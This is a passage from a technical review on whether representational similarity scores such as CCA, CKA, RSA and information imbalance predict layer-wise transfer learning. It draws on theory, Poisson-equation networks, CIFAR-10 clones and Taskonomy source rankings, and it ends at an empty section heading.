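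*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that score each label by the dot product of the input's final representation and a vector for that label, then convert the scores to probabilities. Most classifiers and language models work this way. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final representations differ only by an invertible linear map, so CCA between them is perfect. This result requires the representations and the label vectors to span the whole space, which takes more labels than there are neurons in the last hidden layer. GPT-2 easily meets this condition with its roughly 50,000 possible tokens, but a ten-class classifier with more than nine neurons in that layer cannot.

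Two models can output nearly equal probabilities and still have dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models in which each label has its own cluster of representations, but the clusters are arranged in a different order in each model. As the label vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of the same labels and the divergence between their outputs tends to zero, but their representations get no closer to linear equivalence. Some trained CIFAR-10 models also had substantially different representations despite similarly good performance. On synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations, so it may be safer to infer similar representations from similar outputs in large models. These results all concern networks trained on the same task, and there is no reason to expect closer agreement when the tasks differ.

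The seed baseline solves part of the problem. Suppose outlines and textures work equally well for both task A and task B. If each network learns one or the other at random, pairs trained on the same task differ as often as pairs trained on different tasks, so the shortfall is about zero and the layer correctly counts as general. But if networks trained on A nearly always learn outlines and those trained on B nearly always learn textures, the shortfall is large and the layer wrongly counts as task-specific. A frozen transfer test would reveal this mistake, but adding seeds wouldn't.

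### What exact similarity guarantees

The argument for trusting a high score is better, at least when the similarity is exact. Almudévar and Ortega base it on *usable information*, a concept from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Shannon's mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another to an observer with unlimited computing power. By that standard, an encrypted message reveals as much about the sender's plans as the plain text does, although it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Xu and colleagues therefore specify a *predictive family* V, the set of predictors that the observer is allowed to use. For a representation Z and a label T,

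H_V(T | Z) = the smallest average of −log f[Z](T) over all predictors f in V

I_V(Z → T) = H_V(T | ∅) − H_V(T | Z)

where f[Z](T) is the probability that f gives to the correct label, and ∅ means that the predictor sees no representation. The first quantity is the lowest classification loss that any predictor in the family can reach. The second, the usable information, is how much the representation lowers that loss. If V contains only linear classifiers, a linear probe estimates it. If V contains every possible predictor, it equals mutual information.

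Almudévar and Ortega call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ *functionally similar* for a task if neither adds any information about the label to what the other provides:

I(T; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(T; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0.

Two representations, Z₁ and Z₂, are *representationally similar* if, once either is known, the other adds no information about the network's input. They are *functionally similar* for a task if the same holds for the task's label T. The paper's Corollary 3.10 proves that representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose labels are a deterministic function of the input. Because the input determines the label, a representation that adds nothing about the input adds nothing about the label either.

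This version allows decoders of any complexity, which no real network has. Corollary 4.8 restricts decoders to a family V, which must be closed under composition, meaning that applying one member after another gives another member of V. V must also contain a map ψ that turns Z₁ into Z₂ without error, along with its inverse. For any predictor h that works on Z₂, h(ψ(Z₁)) = h(Z₂) for every input, so applying ψ and then h to Z₁ gives the same loss as applying h to Z₂. Linear maps and rotations are closed under composition, but networks with one hidden layer are not, because stacking two of them produces a deeper network.

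Functional similarity alone doesn't establish generality, since two layers can be equally useless for a task. But if Z₁ comes from a network trained on A and Z₂ from one trained on B, the second network has upper layers that solve B from Z₂. With ψ mapping Z₁ to Z₂, those layers can solve B from Z₁ just as well. When ψ is linear and the layers are fully connected, the new upper layers of a frozen transfer network can represent this solution, because their first weight matrix can absorb ψ. This argument doesn't depend on any assumption about what networks tend to learn.

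The equivalence has to hold on all of task B's inputs, including those outside the sample used for the score, and training has to find the solution. In the 2014 selffer networks, the frozen layers were copied unchanged from the base network, so any similarity score would have been perfect, yet accuracy still fell at layers 3 to 6. Exact similarity can therefore rule out specificity, but not a loss of accuracy from splitting the network and retraining its upper layers.

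Representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity, because it also depends on information that the task doesn't need. For example, let w be a third pattern that separates indoor from outdoor scenes and is orthogonal to u and v. The layers [u, v] and [u, w] separate animals from vehicles equally well, but their linear CKA and mean CCA are both only 0.5.

Almudévar and Ortega tested these relations on 58 trained image classifiers with 14 designs. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers, always within one dataset and one type of network (fully connected or convolutional). To measure representational similarity, they fitted the best map from one layer to the other and recorded R², the share of variance it explained. To measure functional similarity, they used model stitching, which joins the lower part of one network to the upper part of another through a small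 trained layer. They then divided the joined network's accuracy by the accuracy of the network that supplied the upper part. For both measures, they took the lower value of the two directions. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of an accuracy ratio above 0.95 also approached 1. High ratios were also common at low representational similarity, as the theory predicts.

For the fully connected networks, which supplied 2,205 of the pairs, the R² between the standard scores and the fit obtained with a rotation and uniform scaling was 0.937 for CKA, 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA. CKA and RSA are therefore good stand-ins for this kind of fit in those networks, but it may be the wrong kind for transfer. For the layers [√10 u, v] and [u, √10 v] from the previous section, that fit explains 33% of the variance, while an unrestricted linear map explains all of it.

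In none of the 12,459 pairs was one network trained on A and the other on B. The experiment closest to a change of task used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. Almudévar and Ortega kept the networks trained on the 100 classes and gave them new linear classifiers for the 20 groups. Functional similarity was at least as high for the groups as for the classes, with rare exceptions that they attribute to noise in training. They also prove that functional similarity on a task carries over to any coarser version of it. This is useful when B merges classes of A, but most transfer problems don't have that structure.

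### A missing direction

The guarantee concerns exact equivalence, and a score just below 1 can hide a complete failure. Take the layers

X = [√10 u, v] and Y = [√10 u].

Y is a copy of X without the day–night neuron. Here YᵀX has the entries 10 and 0, the norm of XᵀX is √101 and that of YᵀY is 10, so linear CKA is 100 / (10√101), or about 0.995. A probe on X can separate day from night perfectly. With the four photographs used earlier (an animal and a vehicle, each by day and at night), a probe on Y can only guess. The other scores miss the problem to varying degrees:

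| Comparison of X and Y | Value | Value for a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.995 | 1 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance | 0.87 | 1 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, normalised | 0.09 | 0 |
| R² of a linear fit predicting Y from X | 1 | 1 |
| R² of a linear fit predicting X from Y | 0.91 | 1 |

Mean CCA is perfect because it averages over the narrower layer's single direction, which X contains in full. The R² for predicting Y from X is also perfect because X contains all of Y. The missing neuron does affect CKA, Procrustes distance and the R² for predicting X from Y, but the effect shrinks with the neuron's share of the variance. If the variance of u is 100 times that of v instead of ten times, CKA rises to 0.99995 and the R² for predicting X from Y rises to 0.99, while the probe on Y still does no better than chance. So no CKA threshold below 1 is safe for every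 task. RSA, by contrast, uses only the order of the distances, so with these four photographs it stays at 0.87 however weak v becomes.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started from random numbers and adjusted them step by step to maximise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. Along the way they tested whether a linear classifier could extract what the animal was seeing or doing, such as whether it was attending to colour or motion. In one of five datasets, CKA came close to its maximum while the artificial data still encoded this information less well than the recordings did. CKA rose mainly by matching the strongest direction of variance, whereas Procrustes similarity picked up weaker directions much earlier.

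The score needed to recover most of the task information also varied between datasets. On a Procrustes scale from 0 to 1, a score above 0.5 was enough for one dataset, but another required more than 0.8. Cloos and colleagues optimised their data for the score itself, which is not normally done when training a classifier, so trained networks may have this problem less often. The experiment still rules out a universal cut-off for a "good" score.

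### Guarantees for whole families of tasks

A theorem about approximate similarity has to specify which tasks it covers. For linear CKA, Harvey and colleagues average the agreement between penalised readouts over random targets. In the missing-direction example, the readout for u is 10u from both layers, while the readout for v is v from X and 0 from Y. The agreement on u contributes 100 to the average and the failure on v contributes nothing, so the score, though correct for random targets, is useless to someone whose task is v.

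They also give a formula for the worst case, the target on which the two readouts agree least. This is of little use as a guarantee unless the targets are restricted. When there are more inputs than neurons, there are some targets that no linear readout from either layer can fit at all. Agreement on such a target is zero, even when a layer is compared with itself. A useful worst case would have to cover only tasks that at least one of the layers can solve.

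Harvey and colleagues' general formula accepts any pattern of correlation between the targets, so one could average over a narrower family of tasks, such as those that give similar inputs similar labels. One could also insert task B's labels directly, which correctly gives zero agreement for the day–night task. But if one has labels for B, one can simply train a probe on A's layer and measure its accuracy.

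*GULP* fits a ridge regression, with penalty λ on the squared weights, to each of two layers and bounds the gap between the two regressions' predictions for all targets up to a given size. Its definition uses the target with the largest gap, but its formula sums the squared gaps over a complete set of orthogonal targets, which Harvey and colleagues interpret as an average. A sum of squares is never smaller than its largest term, so the formula still gives an upper bound on the largest gap.

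λ determines how sensitive the bound is to a weak direction. Once each layer has a total variance of 1, as GULP requires, the ridge prediction of v is v / (1 + 11λ) from X and zero from Y. With λ = 0.01, these predictions differ by 0.90 of the target's size, and the GULP distance is large. With λ = 1, they differ by only 0.08. That small gap is correct for regression, because the strong penalty shrinks even X's prediction of v close to zero. But a classifier that predicts "day" whenever the output is positive uses only the sign, so it would be right every time with X and at chance with Y. A small gap in squared error therefore does not guarantee similar classification accuracy.

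The paper's bound on the error from using a finite sample of inputs grows as 1/λ³, so its guarantee for weak directions requires far more data when λ is small.

In the paper's own experiment, GULP worked well for the tasks it was designed for. The experiment used 37 networks pretrained on ImageNet, gave 5,000 images random numerical labels and fitted a ridge regression to each network's representation. For each ridge penalty λ tested, GULP with the same λ had the highest rank correlation with how much the networks' predictions differed on new images. However, the random labels matched the family of tasks that the theory assumes, and the experiment measured disagreement between predictions, not success on a new task.

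### Copied inputs and one-way transfer

High similarity can also arise without any useful learning. If the first layer of every network copies its input, the layer is identical for all tasks and every similarity score is perfect. The frozen transfer test also shows no specificity, because a copy made by a network trained on A is as good as one made by a network trained on B. The layer is general by the 2014 definition, but training on A has contributed nothing to B.

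CCA is especially likely to give high scores to layers that have learned nothing. Two linear layers with random, invertible weights have a mean CCA of 1 on the same inputs, because each layer's output can be recovered linearly from the other's. It therefore helps to compare the trained layer with the raw input, and trained networks with untrained ones, as Kornblith and colleagues did. The equivalent check in a transfer experiment is to compare the copied layers with random ones.

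Finally, most of the scores give the same value for A compared with B as for B compared with A, and so does the shortfall from the seed baseline. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* notes this symmetry for SVCCA. Transfer, however, is often asymmetric. Suppose networks trained on A learn X = [√10 u, v] and networks trained on B learn Y = [√10 u]. A's layer then supports everything that B's does, but B's layer fails on any part of A that depends on v. CKA is 0.995 in both directions. In the stitching experiments, Almudévar and Ortega often found that one direction worked much better than the other, although for many pairs the difference was close to zero.

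Corollary 4.8 requires maps in both directions because it concerns mutual similarity, but transfer from A to B needs only the map from A's layer to B's. A linear regression that predicts B's layer from A's therefore fits the question better than a symmetric score, and it also needs no labels. In the example, its R² is 1 from X to Y and 0.91 from Y to X, which at least ranks the two directions correctly.

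When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's, R² depended more on the kind of solution each network had found than on whether the two computed the same function. Layers that kept directions irrelevant to their own task were the best predictors of other layers. This bias is reasonable for transfer, since the extra directions may be useful for other tasks, but it also gives one of the highest scores to a layer that copies its input.

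## Experiments that compare the two methods layer by layer

Very few studies have applied a similarity score and a frozen transfer test to the same layers. The most thorough is *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, by Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018). The assumption that networks converge on features useful for several tasks also comes from this paper. It used networks small enough that hundreds could be trained, and tasks that differed only in a single number.

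### Seven versions of one equation

Each network learned to solve Poisson's equation on a square whose sides run from −1 to 1:

∇²u(x, y) = s(x, y) inside the square, with u = 0 on the edges.

Physically, u is the electric potential in a square with earthed edges, and s describes a small round blob of charge centred at the point (x′, 0). Moving the blob sideways changes the task, and Magill and colleagues used seven positions, from x′ = 0 in the middle of the square to x′ = 0.6, in steps of 0.1.

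Each network receives the coordinates x and y of a point and outputs its estimate of u there. It has four fully connected hidden layers of equal width, with the smooth activation function tanh. ReLU won't work because the training loss contains second derivatives of the output, and a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, so those derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Training uses no labelled examples. The loss is the squared error in the equation at random points inside the square, plus the squared output at random points on the edges. For every position, Magill and colleagues trained four networks from different seeds at each of eight widths between 8 and 192 neurons, for a total of 224 networks.

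These tasks suit a similarity score unusually well. They all have the same inputs, the points of the square, so researchers can compare two networks without choosing between task A's inputs and task B's. The training data are also unlimited and noise-free.

### Three measures from one score

Magill and colleagues changed SVCCA in two ways. They added up the canonical correlations instead of averaging them. Most correlations were close to 1 or 0, so the sum is roughly the number of directions that two layers share. They also reduced SVCCA to CCA by leaving out the step that drops weak directions. According to the supplement to their preprint, they left it out because they had no noise to remove.

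Let S be the sum of the correlations for one layer in two networks. S(self) compares a layer with itself, S(0) compares networks trained at the same position from different seeds, and S(Δ) compares networks whose positions differ by Δ. The paper defines three measures:

intrinsic dimensionality = mean S(self)

reproducibility = mean S(0) / mean S(self)

specificity = average over Δ of |mean S(0) − mean S(Δ)| / mean S(0)

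Reproducibility is the share of a layer's directions that reappear when only the seed changes. In the third and fourth layers at width 20, about 17 of the 20 directions reappeared, which gives a reproducibility of 0.85. Specificity is the shortfall from the seed baseline, divided by that baseline. Because the formula takes absolute values, random variation would give even a perfectly general layer a specificity slightly above 0.

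Intrinsic dimensionality is harder to interpret because it probably depends on numerical precision as well as on the network. In exact arithmetic, CCA between a layer and itself gives a correlation of 1 for every direction with nonzero variance. Yet the first layer of a 192-neuron network scored only about 9, probably because the remaining directions had too little variance for the computer's arithmetic to resolve. Magill and colleagues did notice some numerical instability. Repeated analyses of the same networks gave slightly different directions, although the correlations hardly changed.

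As the networks got wider, the intrinsic dimensionality of the four layers levelled off at about 9, 21, 34 and 52. The nine leading directions of the first layer had the same general structure wherever the charge was. Two were rotated versions of the coordinates x and y, and the others picked out the corners, edges and centre of the square. It makes sense for such features to be general, since the square stays the same when the charge moves. However, the paper doesn't compare trained networks with untrained ones, so we can't tell how many of these directions a random first layer would also have.

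At small and medium widths, specificity was lowest in layer 1, nearly as low in layer 2 and consistently high in layer 4. Layer 3 changed from highly specific to quite general as the networks got wider. All four layers seemed more general than the trend would suggest at width 16, and more specific at width 20. In very wide networks, layers 2 and 3 became more specific again, while layer 4 became somewhat more general.

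### The check against frozen transfer

Magill and colleagues then ran the 2014 protocol on some of the same cases. They took frozen layers from networks trained at x′ = 0 and trained new upper layers on top, either at x′ = 0.6 (the transfer test) or at x′ = 0 again (the control). They did this at widths 8, 16, 20 and 24, and defined transfer specificity as

loss (layers from 0, retrained at 0.6) / loss (layers from 0, retrained at 0).

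A perfectly general layer has a ratio of 1.

| Layer | Loss ratio in the frozen test | SVCCA specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5 | lowest |
| 2 | about 5 | nearly as low as layer 1 |
| 3 | about 64 at width 8, 18 at width 16 | about 5% at width 8, 2% at width 16 |
| 4 | about 100,000 | consistently high |

Four control losses and four transfer losses give 16 possible ratios for each layer. For layers 1 and 2, the ratios varied so much that Magill and colleagues count both layers as general within the error. The control showed possible co-adaptation only at width 8, mostly when they cut the network after layer 3. Unlike in the 2014 experiment, fine-tuning the copied layers brought no improvement over ordinary training. Magill and colleagues describe the agreement between the two methods as "excellent".

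### How far the agreement goes

Both methods show that layers 1 and 2 are general, layer 4 is very specific, and layer 3 is in between. Both also show that layer 3 becomes more general between widths 8 and 16. But the loss ratio ranges from about 5 to 100,000, while SVCCA specificity is never more than a few per cent. One could not predict from a specificity of 2% that frozen transfer would multiply the loss by 18.

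Agreement about the order of the layers is also weak evidence. Specificity usually increases with depth, so numbering the layers from 1 to 4 would have given much the same order. The change in layer 3 is a better test because layer numbers can't predict it, but it is only one change in one layer. The comparison also ends at width 16, where SVCCA made every layer look unusually general.

Most of that fall in SVCCA specificity probably comes from dividing by the baseline. At width 8, two layers can share at most 8 directions, so a specificity of 5% is a shortfall of at most 0.4 directions. At width 16, they can share at most 16, so a specificity of 2% is a shortfall of at most 0.32. The shortfall therefore changed little, while the baseline roughly doubled. The trend looks much weaker in absolute terms, though it is debatable whether specificity should be an absolute number of directions or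 a proportion.

The frozen test also becomes more demanding with depth, while SVCCA makes the same linear comparison at every layer. A network with one frozen layer has three new hidden layers that can compensate for a mismatch. With four frozen layers, only the linear output layer is new, and it has to build the new solution from at most 24 functions of x and y, all learned with the charge in the middle. Part of the jump to 100,000 at layer 4 may therefore come from how little was left to train rather than from a sudden change in the features.

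The control also differs from that of Yosinski and colleagues, who trained the transfer and selffer networks on the same target task. Here the control networks solve the problem at x′ = 0 and the transfer networks at x′ = 0.6, so the ratio includes any difference in difficulty between the two problems. This could explain some of the factor of 5 in the layers that count as general.

The check also covers only one pair of tasks in one direction, whereas SVCCA specificity averages over every distance between positions. *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks* (2018) reports that transfer at a given layer can work better from one dataset to another than in reverse, even when the two are similar in size. Here, when the charge is in the middle, the solution is the same on the left and the right, so the upper layers don't need to encode which side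 a point is on, but they do when the charge is at x′ = 0.6. Transfer from 0.6 to 0 might therefore work much better than the experiment's transfer from 0 to 0.6, and a symmetric score couldn't show the difference.

Finally, the transfer tests did not cover widths 48, 96 and 192, which include the very wide networks with the oddest SVCCA results. Magill and colleagues suspect that they stopped training those networks too early. The losses were still improving in the third decimal place over many evaluations, and networks wider than 24 neurons ended up somewhat worse than those with 24. If they are right, SVCCA may have detected incomplete training, and a transfer test would have helped show whether the layers were any less useful.

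Results from narrow networks may not carry over to wide ones. *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit* (2024) predicts that transfer stops helping when a network's width far exceeds the number of training examples in both tasks, because training then hardly changes the weights. A network with 192 neurons per layer and 50,000 training points at a time is far from that limit, so the theory doesn't explain the odd SVCCA results, but it does show that width can affect transfer itself.

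### The reviewers' objections and the MNIST experiment

NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published the paper's three reviews. The reviewers liked the experiments but doubted how far the conclusions would generalise. One called differential equations a "relatively niche area", noted that tanh neurons and a loss containing second derivatives are unusual, and pointed out that the largest networks had about 150,000 weights, compared with about 25 million in the image classifier ResNet-50. Another wanted to see the layer-by-layer results on CIFAR images. The third suggested transferring between MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, which was the only suggestion that would have tested the central claim on new data.

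Magill and colleagues responded with an experiment on MNIST alone. They again trained networks with four hidden layers, but with ReLU neurons, at widths from 50 to 400 and with three strengths of weight penalty. They used four seeds for each combination. Two reviewers raised their scores after the reply, and the third welcomed the new experiment.

This showed that the first two measures can be computed for ordinary classifiers. But there was only one task, so there was no specificity to calculate and no way to test whether similarity predicts transfer. The paper suggests creating a continuous range of tasks by varying how often each digit appears in training, but leaves this for future work.

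Reproducibility was low in all the MNIST experiments, at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.8 or more in the Poisson networks. Accuracy and intrinsic dimensionality hardly differed between seeds. Magill and colleagues conclude that this task has no unique best representation. The results are rather awkward for their method, which assumes that networks trained on different tasks will converge, because even networks trained on the same task did not. The seed baseline corrects for this variation only on average.

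Many of the directions that differ between seeds may be irrelevant to performance. In the original SVCCA paper, Raghu and colleagues compressed networks to a few leading directions with little loss of accuracy. Magill and colleagues infer that the other directions describe structure that doesn't directly affect performance. Their sum S still gives each of these directions as much weight as one that performance depends on.

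### Imitations of CIFAR-10

Gerace and colleagues also compared activations in their freezing experiments, which used image classifiers of a realistic size and imitations, or "clones", of CIFAR-10. The crudest clone, IsoGM, samples images from round Gaussian distributions that match only the averages of the real data. GM also matches the covariances, which describe how pixel values vary together. The best clones come from autoencoders, networks that compress each photograph into a short list of numbers and reconstruct it from that list. A longer list gives a more faithful image.

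These comparisons used a 28-layer Wide-ResNet, partly because Kornblith and colleagues had found that wider networks learn more similar representations. The setup therefore favours the similarity method.

Their main score was the *information imbalance*, which compares neighbourhoods. For each test image *i*, find its nearest neighbour *j* in one layer of the source network. Then, in the same layer of the target network, count the images that are closer to *i* than *j* is. If this count is nᵢ and there are N test images, the score is

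II = (2/N²) Σnᵢ.

When both layers have the same nearest neighbours, every nᵢ is 0 and so is II. When the source layer carries no information about the target layer, *j* is effectively a random image, so on average about half of the other images are closer to *i* than *j* is, and II is about 1. Lower values therefore mean greater similarity. Rotating a layer or scaling it uniformly leaves the score unchanged, but stretching it in one direction can change it. Unlike CKA, the score can differ depending on which layer is the source, which is an advantage for studying transfer.

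Gerace and colleagues first trained four networks from scratch, one on CIFAR-10 and one on each of three clones, using 50,000 images per dataset. Information imbalance generally rose with depth, with the largest jumps at the layers that discard information by reducing the image's resolution. The network trained on the best autoencoder clone had almost the same neighbourhoods as the CIFAR-10 network until the very last layers. The GM network was nearly equivalent to the CIFAR-10 network up to about the tenth layer and then diverged, while the IsoGM network was visibly dissimilar.

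The frozen networks' accuracy followed the same pattern. CKA and two other neighbourhood measures gave qualitatively similar curves, so the result doesn't depend on one score.

This is stronger evidence than the order of four layers in the Poisson networks, because a similarity score has to rank the clones correctly as well as reproduce the effect of depth, and layer numbers can't predict which clone will transfer best. There was no separate seed baseline, but the best clone comes close to being one. Its images are so similar to the originals that its network probably differs from the CIFAR-10 network not much more than two networks trained from different seeds would differ from each other. The choice of seed is therefore unlikely to explain the much larger differences for GM and IsoGM.

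The agreement is only qualitative. Gerace and colleagues compare the curves by eye and don't calculate a correlation between information imbalance and lost accuracy or give a threshold above which freezing becomes harmful. They write that they couldn't find a practical rule for choosing the best transfer protocol without testing it on target data. Since every clone has the same labels as CIFAR-10, the comparison also doesn't show what happens when the classes change, as they did in the 2014 experiment.

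### Compatible solutions that training doesn't find

Comparing separately trained networks can miss real compatibility. In the earlier experiment, a penalty kept the first ten layers of a CIFAR-10 network close to the weights of a network that had learned GM. Accuracy hardly fell even when the penalty held those layers almost fixed, which Gerace and colleagues call *compliant learning*. Yet without the penalty, the cosine distance between the two networks' first-layer weights was about 0.6, where 0 means they point in the same direction and 1 means they are unrelated.

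This is because CIFAR-10 has many solutions of nearly equal quality. Some are close to the GM network, but training from random weights has no tendency to end up near them.

Comparing activations solved the problem in this case because the representations in the first ten layers were nearly equivalent. This may not always work. In the MNIST experiment, the activations also differed considerably between seeds. A low score can then be a false alarm, as in the earlier example of outlines and textures. The penalty experiment could help identify such cases, but it requires retraining, which the similarity score was supposed to avoid.

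### Why the best depth depends on the amount of target data

Gerace and colleagues' results also include a case that no similarity score of this kind could have predicted. They transferred from the L256 clone, whose autoencoder compresses each image to 256 numbers, to CIFAR-10. Freezing almost all the layers worked best with 128 CIFAR-10 images per class, but retraining all of them worked best with the full training set. Comparing two fully trained networks gives only one similarity value per layer, and the same set of values can't be used to predict both outcomes.

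Freezing more layers reduces overfitting, but the frozen layers may have discarded information that the target task needs, and this loss tends to increase with depth. For *k* frozen layers and *m* target images per class, we can write the error roughly as

error(*k*, *m*) = unavoidable error + D(*k*) + O(*k*, *m*),

where D is the loss from discarded information and O is the loss from overfitting. More data reduces O but leaves D the same. The following invented numbers, in percentage points, show the consequence:

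| Frozen layers | D | O | D + O with 100 images per class | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3,000/*m* | 30.0 | 3.0 | **0.3** |
| 5 | 1 | 1,500/*m* | 16.0 | **2.5** | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 300/*m* | **7.0** | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The best cut moves from eight layers to five and then to two, although the source network and its features stay the same. The similarity between two fully trained networks can help estimate D at most. Estimating O would require knowing the number of target examples, the number of trainable weights and the regularisation.

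The real experiments show the same shift at intermediate levels of similarity, for instance when transferring from GM to CIFAR-10 with between 16 and 5,000 target images per class. At the extremes of similarity, the amount of data mattered less. Freezing everything up to the last layer never helped with the IsoGM clone, even with very few target images. With L256, freezing that much was almost always the best choice, except when the target set was very large. A similarity score may therefore be enough to identify a hopeless source or an excellent one, but it isn't enough to determine how many layers to freeze in the cases in between.

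Data size affects comparisons between networks as well as the choice of depth. In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) compared frozen networks with nearly equal performance on the source task. They trained some of these networks with an additional objective that preserves distinctions needed for a specified family of later tasks. On compatible new tasks, the additional objective raised their measure of reuse by 0.17 when there were few labelled examples. With the full target data, the gain was 0.02, and the confidence interval included zero. The difference between two frozen representations can therefore be large or negligible depending on how many labels are available, so a claim about how general a layer is should include the amount of target data.

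The score is also difficult to use in practice because calculating it requires a network trained on the target task. In these comparisons, that network was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Transfer is most useful when target data are scarce, but someone with 128 images per class can't train an equally good network, and a poor network's features aren't necessarily the ones the target task needs. The published version of the study, *How to Choose the Right Transfer Learning Protocol?* (Gerace, Doimo and colleagues, 2024), proposes comparing representations to choose between source tasks, which is a different use from choosing how many layers to freeze.

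### Later work

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared cross-network similarity with frozen transfer layer by layer in transformers, the design behind most current language models. The closest recent studies either freeze layers or compare representations, but not both.

*What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) reports the full freezing sweep. It studies coordinate networks, which resemble the Poisson networks. Each network stores one image by taking a point in the image as input and giving the colour there as output. Ten images share five hidden layers during training. To store a new image, the experimenters freeze the first few shared layers and retrain the rest from random weights.

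The best number of frozen layers was two in one network design and one in the other, regardless of the source and target datasets. In all six combinations of design and source dataset, the last frozen layer at the best cut was the one whose weight matrix had the highest *stable rank*:

stable rank = Σσᵢ² / σ₁²,

where the σᵢ are the matrix's singular values and σ₁ is the largest. A high stable rank means that the layer responds with comparable strength to many directions in its input. Freezing at that layer improved the average quality of the stored images by 3.1 decibels in one design and 1.3 in the other, compared with fine-tuning every layer.

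This statistic needs neither a second network nor any target data. However, the best depth never varied within a design, so the six successes are closer to two independent successes. Picking one of five layers at random for each design would have a 1 in 25 chance of getting both right. A statistic calculated only from the source network's weights also couldn't account for the changes in the best depth that Gerace and colleagues found when they varied the amount of target data.

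*Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) uses similarity only within a single network, to choose which layers of a language model to fine-tune. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices while the original weights stay fixed. The paper compares each layer's input with its output and adds these matrices to the layers that change the representation most. With half the usual number of matrices, the results were comparable to those of the full method. The size of this change does not measure specificity, because a layer that changes its input a lot may be important for one task while its features could still be useful for many others.

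Some transformer studies compare similarity with transfer results, but for whole models or languages rather than individual layers. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested three multilingual models on transfer between African languages. For recognising names in text, the rank correlation between CKA and transfer performance was 0.03 in one model, −0.04 in another and 0.38 in the third, with 132 language pairs for each.

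*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) tested how well several scores predict the results of aligning separately trained models and of merging models into one. Linear CKA reached only 0.34 for alignment and 0.25 for merging on the paper's measure of predictive performance, while nearest-neighbour overlap reached 0.82 and 0.42. Neither study froze layers at different depths, so their results can't settle the question for individual layers. But information imbalance is also based on nearest neighbours, so a freezing experiment on transformers should probably include such a score alongside CKA.

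## Using similarity to rank source tasks and pretrained models

Someone with a new task and a collection of pretrained networks has to choose which network to start from. A similarity score could help here even if it is a poor guide to individual layers, because it only has to put the candidates in the right order. A mismatch of scale like the one in the Poisson experiment doesn't matter, provided that sources with higher scores transfer better. Researchers also usually compare the same layer in every candidate, so differences in depth can't explain why similarity scores agree with transfer results. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best candidate is better than random initial weights.

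### Taskonomy, the expensive reference

Checking a ranking requires the true order, which means running the transfers. Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) did this in *Taskonomy* for 26 visual tasks, from edge detection to scene classification. They collected 4 million interior images from about 600 buildings and labeled every image for every task, so differences between datasets can't explain differences in transfer. Each task had its own network, with a ResNet-50-type encoder that turned the image into a representation and a decoder that turned the representation into the task's output.

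To test transfer from one task to another, they froze the first task's encoder and trained a new network with two convolutional layers on top. This is the frozen transfer test at a single cut. They kept the new network small and, in the main experiments, trained it on only 16,000 images to reward information that is easy to extract. The design has no selffer control, but a ranking hardly needs one if the cut damages every source about equally.

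Losses on different tasks have different units, so Zamir and colleagues compare sources by how often one gives a better result than another on the same target. If source *a* gives a better result than source *b* on 80% of the test images, *a* counts as 80/20 = 4 times as good. These ratios form a matrix, and its principal eigenvector gives the sources' final scores. For example, if *a* is 4 times as good as *b*, *b* is twice as good as *c*, and *a* is 8 times as good as *c*, the scores are in the proportion 8 : 2 : 1. Real ratios are rarely this consistent, so the eigenvector is usually a compromise between them.

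Transfer worked better from surface normals (the directions in which surfaces face) to depth than from depth to normals, even though one can calculate normals from a depth map by differentiation. The rankings also held up on other data. Their rank correlation with results on ImageNet was 0.82 for object classification, and with results on Places, a dataset of scenes, it was 0.86 for scene classification. The rankings apply only to transfer, though. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019) reports notable differences between the tasks that transfer well to each other and the tasks that one network can usefully learn at the same time.

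Zamir and colleagues trained about 3,000 transfer networks, some of which combined several sources. This took 47,886 GPU hours, or about five and a half years on a single GPU.

### The same ranking from 500 images

Dwivedi and Roig tried to reproduce the ranking with RSA, using 500 random images and the published Taskonomy networks for 20 tasks. They compared the encoders' final outputs, taken after a layer that compresses 2,048 channels to 8. Taskonomy's transfer networks received this same output, so the score and the transfer test use the same features. They ranked the sources for each target by the RSA score between each source's network and the target's own network.

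They had transfer results for 17 of the tasks. Averaged over these targets, the correlation between the RSA scores and transfer performance was 0.70 (Pearson) or 0.76 (Spearman). The source with the highest RSA score was usually a good choice, though often not the best one:

| True rank of the source that RSA put first | Targets, out of 17 | Expected from a random choice among 16 sources |
|---|---|---|
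| Best | 7 | 1.1 |
| In the top three | 14 | 3.2 |
| In the top five | 16 | 5.3 |

Random choice is an easy baseline to beat. The tasks fall into families, such as 2D (edges), 3D (depth, normals) and semantic (recognising objects and scenes), and the RSA scores largely grouped them by family. Picking any source from the target's own family would probably also do much better than chance, but the comparison doesn't include this rule. The families disappeared when Dwivedi and Roig applied RSA to the labels instead of the activations, so the networks did contain information that the form of the output doesn't.

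They also computed the scores at each of the encoder's four blocks. In block 1, the scores were very high for every pair of tasks, regardless of type. One would expect this of a general layer, but it makes block 1 useless for ranking. If every source has nearly the same features there, the small differences that remain may come from the training seed. The scores fell with depth, and the families were clearly visible only in the compressed output. Ranking sources therefore requires a layer that is at least somewhat specific.

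### Good sources, bad sources and near-ties

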